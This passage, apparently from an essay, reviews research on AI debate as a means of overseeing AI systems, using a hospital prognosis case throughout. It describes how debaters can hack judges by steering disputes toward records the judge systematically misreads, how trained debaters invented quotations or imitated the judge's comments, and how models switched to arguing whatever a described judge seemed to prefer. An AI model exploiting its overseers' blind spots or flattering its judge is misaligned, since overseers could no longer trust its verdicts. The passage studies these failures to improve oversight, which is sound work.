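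It is also unclear whether the critic needs to train. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating many answers and selecting those that did best with the judge. More rounds of debate reduced judge hacking, but optimizing the critic as well as the solver had no measurable benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in early experiments that a critic that did not learn was no better than none.

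### When does a critic help?

A hospital that wanted to use debate would need a way to predict whether it would improve the committee member's judgment. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for one. An AI model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a copy of the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model from the same company then judged whether the solution was correct. This judge could see the whole problem and the solution.

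In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate gave better results than a solver arguing alone for three of five pairs of models, with gains of 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in plain accuracy. The other two pairs showed no reliable gain. In later tests on mathematics, two of three pairs improved, by 2.5 and 5.0 points.

In the programming and puzzle experiments, debate helped when two conditions held:

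- The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The judge checked the critic's claims for itself and did not just summarize them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was one of the judges that did not benefit. The researchers examined a sample of its correct verdicts and found that it had checked the solution in 82% of them when only the solver took part, and in 31% when a critic was present. It seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking the solution itself.

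These conditions are plausible, but with only five pairs they remain a hypothesis. Both conditions held for the pairs that improved and neither held for the others, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues also suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting whatever a better critic tells them, which would make a judge no more reliable than its critic. The judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, though those questions were probably harder too.

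A judge who saw only the solution and one critique did about as well as a judge who read the whole debate, so rebuttals added almost nothing. In the theory of debate, further rounds matter because they narrow a dispute to a point that the judge can check, but these critics could often name such a point immediately, such as an input on which the program would fail. Further rounds may still help in training, where Kenton and colleagues and Gould and colleagues both found some benefit.

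A commenter on the work objected that it did not test adversarial debate and amounted to "a scaffolded grader". The critic was free to agree with the solver, and neither had been trained to win by deception. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a second opinion helps, but it provides little evidence about whether honest argument would beat a capable liar.

### Would cooperation work better?

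If competition encourages tricks, perhaps AI systems should try to resolve their disagreements together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level. They selected 620 cases in which two AI consultants had given different answers and one was right.

In the debates, each consultant had to defend its original answer. In what Jiang and colleagues call disagreement resolution, the consultants instead looked for the crux of their dispute, such as a premise or a step in the reasoning. After each exchange, either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then judged the result.

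| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who did not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, which scored 49.2%. Since one of the two consultants was always right, a judge could have matched debate's score by tossing a coin between their answers. Always following the more accurate consultant would have worked slightly better, on average, than disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution beat the better consultant in one of the two pairs, 67.6% to 64.9%, but fell well short in the other.

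The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The method therefore relied almost entirely on the consultants to find the right answer. They sometimes agreed on a wrong one, and the judge nearly always accepted it.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally honest and acknowledge that a dishonest system could undermine either method. Cooperation may improve answers from systems that people already trust, but oversight is also supposed to catch systems that they shouldn't trust. Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. With one pair of consultants, it did better than debate for the weakest judges and slightly worse for stronger ones.

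### Where debate did well

Debate tended to help when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't and could point to evidence for it. They could produce a quotation in the story experiments, a scientific source in the COVID-19 experiment, and an input that broke the program in the programming experiment. Carro and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception, because the debaters had no special source to quote. Single judges' accuracy still rose by about 16 percentage points, more than in the COVID-19 experiment, although it started and ended lower.

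The gap in ability between debaters and judge also seems to matter. A judge almost as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, while a far weaker one may be unable to follow the argument. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best between these extremes, but they did not vary the gap directly. Their human judges probably faced the largest gap, yet benefited more than most of the AI judges.

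Debate may also look better with today's AI systems than it would with more capable liars. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for wrong answers, and that models argue more effectively for what they already believe. If so, the honest side in some of these experiments may have won partly because its opponent argued badly. Training a system to win could remove this advantage, perhaps beginning with invented quotations like those in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

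All of these experiments used questions with known answers because the researchers needed them to measure the judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues point out that the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs often have no agreed answer. On such topics, an experiment can show that a debate changed people's minds but not that it improved their judgment. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones.

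## What if the judges share the same mistakes?

In most debate experiments, researchers choose the questions and report how often the judges are right on average. In training, the debaters influence which small question the judge decides. If they can learn which questions a judge tends to get wrong, they can steer disputes toward them, and high average accuracy offers little protection.

### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

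In the earlier debate about 1,024 patient records, the proposer stated how many patients died within six months, and ten rounds of halving left one record for the judge to read. Suppose the proposer honestly gives the true number, 500, and the judge would read 99% of the records correctly. The judge would misread the other 1%, about ten records, as those of survivors because the hospital entered these patients' deaths in an unusual way.

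A dishonest challenger that has learned how this judge reads records can win. It falsely claims that 500 is too high, and in each round it names the half containing one of those ten records. The proposer eventually has to defend the true claim that the patient in that record died, but the judge misreads the record and rules for the challenger. A challenger that chose halves at random would win only about 1% of the time.

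The proposer does better against this judge by saying 490, the total the judge would reach by reading every record. Training would therefore reward the wrong number. An error of ten deaths in 500 may not matter much, but some questions, such as whether any patient died after taking a particular drug, depend on a single record, and one misreading could reverse the answer.

A more accurate judge helps, but a longer dispute can end on any of a larger number of records. A judge who gets one small question in 10,000 wrong would probably make no mistakes among the 1,024 records that ten rounds of halving can reach. Twenty rounds can reach more than a million, and the same judge would misread about 105 of them. Each extra round doubles the material a debate can cover, which makes debate efficient, but it also doubles the number of records the judge might misread.

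Winning in this way is judge hacking. It doesn't require an intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever wins. For example, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver that learned to imitate the judge's comments. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions that trained debaters' disputes end on, which may be very strange. In the example, the judge is wrong about 1% of all records but is wrong about every record the challenger chooses.

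### Noise and systematic error

Random mistakes are much less dangerous. Suppose a second judge has a 10% chance of misreading any record, perhaps through tiredness. This judge makes ten times as many mistakes as the first, but no challenger can know in advance which records the judge will misread. If five such judges read a record independently, their majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time, but a majority vote doesn't help when all five misunderstand the same unusual entry.

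Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to show before trusting a system trained through debate. They expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by bias or emotion. If an AI model imitates human judges, the developer has to limit both how far the people systematically depart from the truth and how far the model systematically departs from the people. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low these errors would need to be.

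The UK AISI post suggests a way to tolerate some systematic errors without knowing where they are. The challenger may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%, so the proposer wins only if its argument would hold despite any set of mistakes of that size. With 1,024 records, the challenger could overrule about ten of the judge's readings. The claim that most of these patients died within six months would still hold if 700 had died, but not if 515 had, because removing ten deaths would leave fewer than half.

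One objection in the comments is that some answers depend on so few judgments that the challenger could overrule all of them. Another is that nobody can measure the share of wrong answers on questions without an answer key. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could give more accurate answers for comparison. Failing that, developers could raise the permitted share until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the method can allow for, but not how often people are wrong.

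### The case for studying judges

Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. Debate could lead a biased judge to unbiased verdicts if the judge is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, but debaters will learn to confirm the bias if the judge enjoys hearing it confirmed. They suspected that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, though they called this only an intuition and thought the threshold might vary widely between questions.

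They wanted social scientists to test whether people are good enough judges, initially with human debaters because AI systems could not yet debate well. In an informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson, who believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side.

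Irving and Askell also warned against testing judges with randomly chosen debaters, since honest people might win only because their opponents had not practiced lying. The relevant test is whether judges can find the truth when both sides argue as well as possible. Experiments still rarely meet this standard. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results show how judges do on average, not how they would do on the worst claims debaters could steer them towards.

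Irving also co-wrote a more recent call for such research, *AI alignment is a human problem*, with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. They write that the cognitive and social properties of the human judgments used in training "remain strikingly under-examined".

### What sways human judges?

Making AI systems more persuasive doesn't necessarily make them more truthful, as Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in a 2025 study of conversations about politics. But the people in those conversations heard from only one AI system, whereas debate is supposed to expose false claims by giving an opponent the chance to attack them.

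In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style can still sway judges when they hear both sides. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Some debates were plain. In the others, one side used a style that could appeal to judges without adding real support, such as greater length or technical-sounding language. Each of the 369 judges saw one debate and received a bonus if they chose the real culprit.

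On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of the people who saw a manipulated debate could tell which side was using the style. Those who could tell chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who couldn't.

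The experiment may exaggerate the problem. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one AI judge in the expected direction and none in the opposite direction. They also rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the new material. A capable opponent might have pointed out a fallacy or told the judge to ignore the jargon. But these debaters were only following instructions about style. Debaters trained against human judges might find subtler and more effective styles.

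The styles helped the truthful side as well as the dishonest one, so their effects might cancel out if both debaters learned to use them equally well. A bias that helps only one answer is more dangerous. If people naturally find a certain false explanation more satisfying than the true one, the honest debater can't use the same advantage.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap could come from speaking order or from differences between the stories, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The first two may have been easier.

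### When does a jury help?

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, has proposed replacing the single judge with a jury. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining votes can amplify a bias that jurors share.

In the records example, suppose each juror misreads 1% of the records, and a given juror always misreads the same ones. The table shows how many of the 1,024 records the majority would misread on average, depending on how much the jurors' mistakes overlap.

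| Jurors | Unrelated mistakes | Half of each juror's mistakes shared by all | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.1 | 10.2 |

A dishonest challenger needs only one record that the majority of jurors misreads. With five jurors whose mistakes are unrelated, the challenger has only about a 1% chance of finding one. If the jurors share half their mistakes, about five such records remain no matter how large the jury is.

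A jury can also do worse than a single juror. Condorcet's formula implies that if a misleading argument fools each juror more than half the time, and the jurors err independently, it will fool the majority even more often.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, raises several open questions about how to design such juries, including whether they should combine people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues, who cite the paper, tried this by having people read a debate and then discuss it with two AI models. The people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily have been due to chance.

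### How alike are AI judges' mistakes?

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so developers could afford large juries of them. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether this would help. They had AI models decide which of two answers was better and measured how strongly errors were correlated across repeated votes by the same model. A correlation of 0 means the errors were independent, and 1 means that a model that got a question wrong once got it wrong every time.

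On a benchmark of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Suppose a judge is wrong 30% of the time and its errors have a correlation of 0.95. If its first vote on a question is wrong, its second will be wrong about 97% of the time, compared with 30% if its errors were independent.

Extra votes therefore added almost nothing. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, both worse than tossing a coin. Juries that combined different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing model families isn't enough to restore independence when the models all receive the same prompt. Mixing can still help, though. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped a mixed panel of seven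 models but not a panel of seven copies of one model.

Some of the errors were systematic. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts. The newest MiniMax model was much more accurate but still changed 14.7%. A developer can easily control for order by showing each pair in both orders, but it is harder to correct for a bias that nobody has thought to test.

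*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about using AI systems for safety research. These systems share weights, training processes and data, and human researchers share biases too. If a developer mistakes agreement among them for independent confirmation, the safety assessment could be badly wrong even if no single piece of evidence is. A jury of people and AI models may likewise be less varied than it looks, because the models learned largely from what people wrote.

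### Confidence, training and abstention

A jury could give more weight to confident members. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether it would help to discount judgments that people are unsure of, or judgments from people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Identifying people whose confidence is a poor guide requires questions with known answers.

Weighting votes by confidence did best in the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, but a quarter of the most confident verdicts were still wrong. A debater would most like to find those mistakes, and this weighting could give them even more influence.

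Developers could also select and train better judges. Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges", like the amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals. Even brief training in probability improved people's forecasts a year or more later. But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. If developers had no answer key and picked the judges who agreed most with other judges, they might select for the mistakes that everyone shares.

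Training might also target particular weaknesses. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, versus 46% for the others. It might therefore help to ask judges to check the evidence for each claim before deciding. But the people who focused on physical evidence may have been better judges anyway, and the experiment didn't test whether telling others to do the same would help.

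Judges could also decline to answer. Irving and Askell wrote that "our most powerful intervention is to give up" on questions that people can't judge well, and to stop AI systems from pretending to answer them. The rules of a debate would have to specify how to score an abstention. If it counts as a draw, a losing debater has a reason to make the dispute confusing. If it counts against the proposer, a challenger can defeat true claims by confusing the judge.

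Abstaining also works only if judges can tell when they aren't able to judge a question reliably. The judge in the records example would have had no reason to abstain, because the ten misleading records looked clear.

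## Can debate-based oversight be trusted with moral questions?

Answers to some of the small questions at the end of a moral debate can't be checked against a record, the way a judge's reading of a patient's file can. If a hospital uses debate to decide whether a doctor may hide a prognosis, the verdict can depend on who answers those questions, even when nobody lies or gets a fact wrong.

### The prognosis case as a debate tree

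Suppose one AI system argues that the doctor should tell the patient, and another argues that the doctor should not. The case for telling rests on four smaller claims, and the opponent can challenge any of them.

| Claim | How a judge could settle it |
|---|---|
| The patient will probably die within months | Compare the doctor's estimate with the records of similar patients |
| The patient has not asked to be kept in the dark | Read the notes and the admission form, and ask the nurses |
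| The news would cause less lasting distress than the family fears | Check what studies of similar patients found |
| The control the patient would gain matters more than the peace of mind the patient would lose | Weigh one against the other |

The claims about survival, the patient's requests and distress are mostly factual. Debaters could narrow a dispute about distress to one sentence in a study.

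The last claim is evaluative. The debaters can break it down too, for example by comparing silence with overriding a patient's refusal of treatment. But the judge still has to decide how much weight to give the comparison.

After reflection, the two committee members, Ines and Tomas, put 0.7 and 0.2 of the weight on control, respectively, and the rest on peace of mind. They agreed that telling scores 8 out of 10 for control and 3 for peace of mind, and that silence scores 2 and 8. Suppose they now judge the same flawless debate, in which both systems state only truths and every relevant fact comes out. They learn that most patients recover from the first shock, so both raise telling's score for peace of mind from 3 to 5. Ines then favors telling, by 7.1 to 3.8, while Tomas favors silence, by 6.8 to 5.6.

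The facts still made a difference, because they changed how much weight on control a judge needs in order to favor telling.

| Telling's score for peace of mind | Telling wins if the weight on control is above | Ines (0.7) | Tomas (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | Tell | Stay silent |
| 5 | 0.33 | Tell | Stay silent |
| 7 | 0.14 | Tell | Tell |

Before they reflected, Ines's weight was 0.5 and Tomas's was 0.4, so a score of 5 would have been enough for them to agree. After reflecting, Tomas will change his verdict only if the score rises above 6.5. Whether good factual debate can settle a moral dispute therefore depends on how far apart the judges' values are and how much the facts turn out to matter.

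The debate theorems guarantee a verdict that matches what a specified procedure would produce with the human oracle's answers. The correct output is therefore "tell the patient" if Ines is the oracle and "stay silent" if Tomas is. Both debates can meet the guarantee because it is relative to the human judgments the procedure uses.

A more thorough debate would not remove the difference. UK AISI's safety case for debate compares a debate's verdict with the result of a process that would take far more work, in which the systems would produce every possible argument and counterargument, and human judges, or models imitating them, would rule at the end of every branch. That process would still favor telling if Ines ruled on every branch, and silence if Tomas did.

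The doctor might never find out that the verdict depended on the judge. Debaters are allowed to choose the same answer, so two systems that know Ines will judge may both argue for telling. The transcript would then give the doctor no sign that Tomas, who is just as careful, would have decided differently.

### What would the verdict mean?

Suppose Ines judges the debate and finds for telling. A realist can treat her verdict as evidence of a moral fact independent of her only by also assuming that people like Ines are more likely to favor telling if telling is right. The debaters' abilities do not support that assumption. A superhuman system might find every relevant fact, but the verdict would still depend on Ines's 0.7, which her upbringing or evolution may have shaped in ways unrelated to the truth.

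A constructivist would need to know that Ines gave control the weight she would have given it under the right procedure. If that procedure is supposed to bring all rational people to one answer, at least one of the two committee members has not completed it, and nothing in the debate shows which. On Sharon Street's version of constructivism, what the doctor has reason to do depends on the doctor's own values, so Ines's verdict would help only if her values resemble the doctor's in the relevant ways.

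A relativist would say the hospital needs to decide whether to apply the moral standards of the doctor's profession, the patient's community or the committee, and then show that Ines judges as that group would. The choice matters most when the patient's family and the doctor come from different traditions, which is also when a hospital is most likely to want an outside opinion.

### Would a truthful system do what people want?

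These further premises concern the judge's values, not the debaters' honesty. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led one of the early successful debate experiments, raises a related objection to the argument that making a system truthful would solve alignment because developers could then just ask it what the right thing to do is. He thinks this argument starts with the modest claim that oversight will lead to whatever conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach, then slides to the much bolder claim that it will therefore produce true answers to moral questions. He rejects the bolder claim because developers have no good training signal for such answers.

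Michael describes two gaps that arise even for the less ambitious aim of doing what a particular person wants. What people say they want may differ from what they actually want (the specification gap), and what they want may differ from what they would want on reflection (the idealization gap).

Suppose the doctor tells the hospital's AI system, "Don't upset my patients." An overseer who checks only whether the system followed the instruction might approve of hiding every fatal prognosis. But the doctor may also want patients to be able to trust what they hear and not have thought to say so, which would be a specification gap. The doctor may favor silence partly because they dread a painful conversation, and might want something else after thinking it over. This is an idealization gap, and asking the doctor for a more detailed instruction would not close it.

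Having the doctor judge the debates during training is one response, but Michael thinks it would create new problems. Debaters need to understand a person's values to know which arguments are relevant, and people's values differ, so no single debater will suit everyone. Training on a large scale also requires an AI model of the judge. This seems feasible for standards of truthfulness, which most people can share, but it is harder when the model has to represent many people with different needs, including some who were not involved in training. The judgments would also still come from the actual doctor, because the idealized one does not exist.

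Michael proposes to study this with "specification sandwiching". In ordinary sandwiching, researchers give a non-expert an AI assistant and a method such as debate, then test whether the non-expert's judgments become as good as an expert's. The name refers to the AI's ability, which lies between the non-expert's and the expert's.

Specification sandwiching starts with a person who can judge their immediate preferences but may not understand them well. The person writes an incomplete description of what they want, and a second AI system helps them reflect and improve it. The researchers then train a system on the improved description using scalable oversight. If all goes well, the person ends up understanding their own values better, and the system acts on that understanding.

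But the comparison with experts fails in an important way, because the improved person is a product of the process under test, while an expert's answers don't depend on how well the experiment goes. When asked how anyone would know that the new description was better, Michael said that the person should be able to look back and see that they had been mistaken. He admitted that a system could manipulate someone into saying this, and suggested working out when such a statement is trustworthy and keeping the process within those conditions. The proposal therefore still needs a way to tell learning from manipulation. Running the reflection several times, with different AI assistants and the arguments in a different order, would be a partial check. If the doctor reached a different view each time, the final approval would mean little, but even a consistent view might rest on a bias that all the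 assistants shared.

### A safety case that leaves values out

UK AISI's safety case avoids the mistake Michael describes because it doesn't assume that honest debate is enough. Developers also need evidence that the systems are not deliberately avoiding winning arguments, and a way to stop them from winning with arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Finally, they need what UK AISI calls good human input, meaning that the human judgments used in training reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up.

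UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's judgments with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may not judge other things well. Without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones. The last claim in the prognosis debate is even harder to check, because researchers would need to know what weight Tomas should have given before they could call his 0.2 a bias.

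The safety case therefore covers a much easier setting than a hospital. It describes a system that helps an AI company with its own research, and excludes questions that involve value judgments. UK AISI chose this setting partly because it expects people's moral and emotional biases to matter less there. The argument also allows for a small error rate, so it holds only if a few wrong answers can't do much damage. A hospital might tolerate a small error rate across all its patients, but a single wrong decision about whether to tell a patient their prognosis could seriously harm that patient.

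Values are hard to leave out even in a research company. The system's tasks include helping developers prioritize research directions, which depends partly on what the developers think is important. Li and colleagues observe that many tasks people want AI systems to do have subjective or fuzzy descriptions and involve many small decisions that could reasonably go several ways.

UK AISI also suggests letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Blocking a misleading question about statistics might leave other ways to reach an answer, but blocking the question of how much control matters would leave the prognosis debate without a verdict. That may be the right result, but the moral question would remain unanswered.

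UK AISI says that nobody can yet make a strong argument for a system's safety on this basis, and it lists the step from honesty to alignment among the open problems. Its position is therefore closer to Michael's than it first appears, since both treat honest answers as useful but insufficient. The safety case doesn't cover the evaluative part of the prognosis question, so it gives hospitals no reason to trust debate with that part.

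### What happens when AI systems argue about morality?

Experiments on moral questions can show what influences the arguments and the verdicts, even without an answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four AI models each question repeatedly, in different words, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs, though they acknowledge this is a weak way to measure belief.

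Before each turn-by-turn debate, a model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. The researchers had written the description to suggest that the judge would disagree with the model. For example, a model that had put doing one's duty above retribution read about a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. Models frequently abandoned their own answer and defended the one the judge seemed likely to prefer, but they rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

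Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates, with instructions to be objective. All four debaters were more persuasive to this judge when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

The support is limited, because a model can sincerely defend a moral mistake. Similar training may also have given the judge and the debaters similar beliefs, in which case the judge would often have favored the sincere side already. Whoever was arguing, the judge gave the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time in debates and 78% when it heard a single consultant. The researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial role, but some of the answers may also have been fairly obvious, since the researchers included some dilemmas of low ambiguity.

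When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. A different AI model also compared the arguments without knowing what the debaters believed. It rated arguments that went against a debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant than those that matched them, even though they persuaded the judge less often. Judges therefore can't assume that the better-written argument is the sincere one.

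If a hospital's system behaved like these models and knew something about the committee, it might argue for telling in front of Ines and for silence in front of Tomas. The experiment doesn't show how often people would go along with this, because no person judged the debates.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had AI models deliberate without a separate judge. The models had to decide who, if anyone, was to blame in 1,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose the stories on which commenters disagreed most. In one, a woman's partner accepted his daughter's thanks for a dinner he had bought with money from the couple's joint account.

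In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's reasons and could revise its verdict, for up to four rounds. In the other, they took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. The instructions said that finding the correct verdict was the top priority and that models should not change their verdicts just to agree.

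OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stuck to verdicts it had already given but readily adopted one that it saw before answering. When it and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 3.1% of their deliberations, and Claude revised its own in 28.2%. When they answered in turn, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did.

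When all three models took turns, they reached the same verdict on virtually every story, but that verdict could depend on the order in which they went. GPT-4.1's usual verdict was that the person telling the story was not to blame. When it went first and Claude went last, more than 70% of the deliberations ended with that verdict. The effect disappeared when Claude went second. A hospital that asked several AI systems to confer might therefore get a unanimous answer that depended heavily on their speaking order.

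The models also differed in which values they mentioned, much as Ines and Tomas do. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. When two models moved from disagreement to agreement, the values they cited became 30% to 60% more similar. They may have persuaded each other about what mattered, or changed their verdicts first and then borrowed reasons to match. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

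Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and describe the models as already outdated, so newer systems may behave differently. The format was also cooperative, so the results are little evidence of whether a human judge could resist a dishonest debater. But a verdict that changes with the speaking order isn't based on the story itself, so hospitals could test a moral deliberation by rerunning it with the order reversed and distrusting any verdict that changed.

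### What could the hospital do with a debate?

The most cautious option is to confine debate to the factual parts. The systems would argue about the patient's chances, requests and likely distress, and the committee would weigh them. Experiments on factual questions give this some support. In the 2026 study of unfamiliar science, Carro and colleagues also found that judges who began with low confidence gained more from debate. Committee members who feel sure of the moral answer may also feel sure of the facts that support it, so they might gain less.

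However, separating facts from values takes some judgment. Whether the patient "has not asked to be kept in the dark" seems like a factual question, but if the patient changed the subject whenever a doctor mentioned scans, someone has to decide whether that counts as asking. UK AISI also warns that a debater could use one word with different meanings in different parts of an argument, and that judges who see only the end points might miss it. Moral words are easy to misuse this way. For example, a system could argue that silence preserves the patient's "hope", meaning hope of recovery in one place and hope of a peaceful death in another. To catch the change, the committee would need to see the whole argument, including the definitions.

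A debate could also produce a description of the disagreement instead of a verdict. In the example, the most useful result might be: "Telling is better for anyone who puts more than a third of the weight on control, as Ines does and Tomas does not." This gives the doctor more information than either judge's verdict, and it shows what further evidence about distress could change. Jiang and colleagues similarly have AI systems look for the crux of their dispute, but they aim for cruxes that a judge can verify. Here the crux would be a difference in values, which the systems would have to leave open.

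Human debaters can show an audience where they disagree before either tries to win. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate on AI oversight, held in August 2026, between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate. They began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and used the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. When Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions could not align superhuman AI, Irving signaled strong disagreement.

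Training AI systems to report disagreements honestly would be harder. A debater who was losing on the facts could claim that the dispute was about values, just as it could claim that a question was too hard to settle. The hospital could guard against this by asking several judges to decide the case from the same agreed facts. If they all agreed, the dispute had probably been factual. If they still split, a difference in values would be more plausible, though some judges might just have misunderstood the case.

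Several judges could also form a permanent panel with varied moral views. That would stop one person's weights from deciding everything, but the outcome would depend heavily on who was chosen. In the Los Angeles survey, about 54% of respondents favored telling the patient. If a hospital drew eleven of them at random, a majority of the panel would favor telling about 60% of the time. For eleven European American respondents, the figure would be about 91%, and for eleven Korean American respondents, about 15%. Drawing a larger panel from any one group would make its answer more predictable, but would not provide a better reason to accept it.

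The panel could average its members' weights instead of counting votes, so that 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.45. With the original scores, silence wins 5.3 to 5.25, and after the debate about distress, telling wins 6.35 to 5.3. A debate about facts can therefore change the outcome of a case on which the members would otherwise be deadlocked. But averaging treats each member's values as equally worth accommodating, which is a moral position that Ines and Tomas might both reject. Averaging is easier to defend as a fair way to settle a dispute than as a way to find out who is right.

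Finally, the hospital could keep its moral conclusions open to revision. For a single patient, this favors waiting to share the news, since the doctor can't take it back. But waiting also does harm when the patient has only months to live, and a patient who dies uninformed can never get that time back. So the doctor would need to set a date for reconsidering and list the changes, such as a direct question from the patient, that would reopen the matter sooner.

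Revision matters even more for a system that advises many hospitals. If developers had trained such a system on the judgments of American doctors in 1961, it would probably have learned to recommend hiding a cancer diagnosis, and nearly all the judges would have approved. By the late 1970s, nearly all of them would have disapproved. Retraining the system on new judgments could reflect such a change, but only if doctors still formed their own opinions. If they had spent those years taking the system's advice, they might have repeated its old judgments. A hospital that wants to be able to revise its conclusions therefore has a reason to ask Ines and Tomas what they think before they read the debate, and to record their answers.
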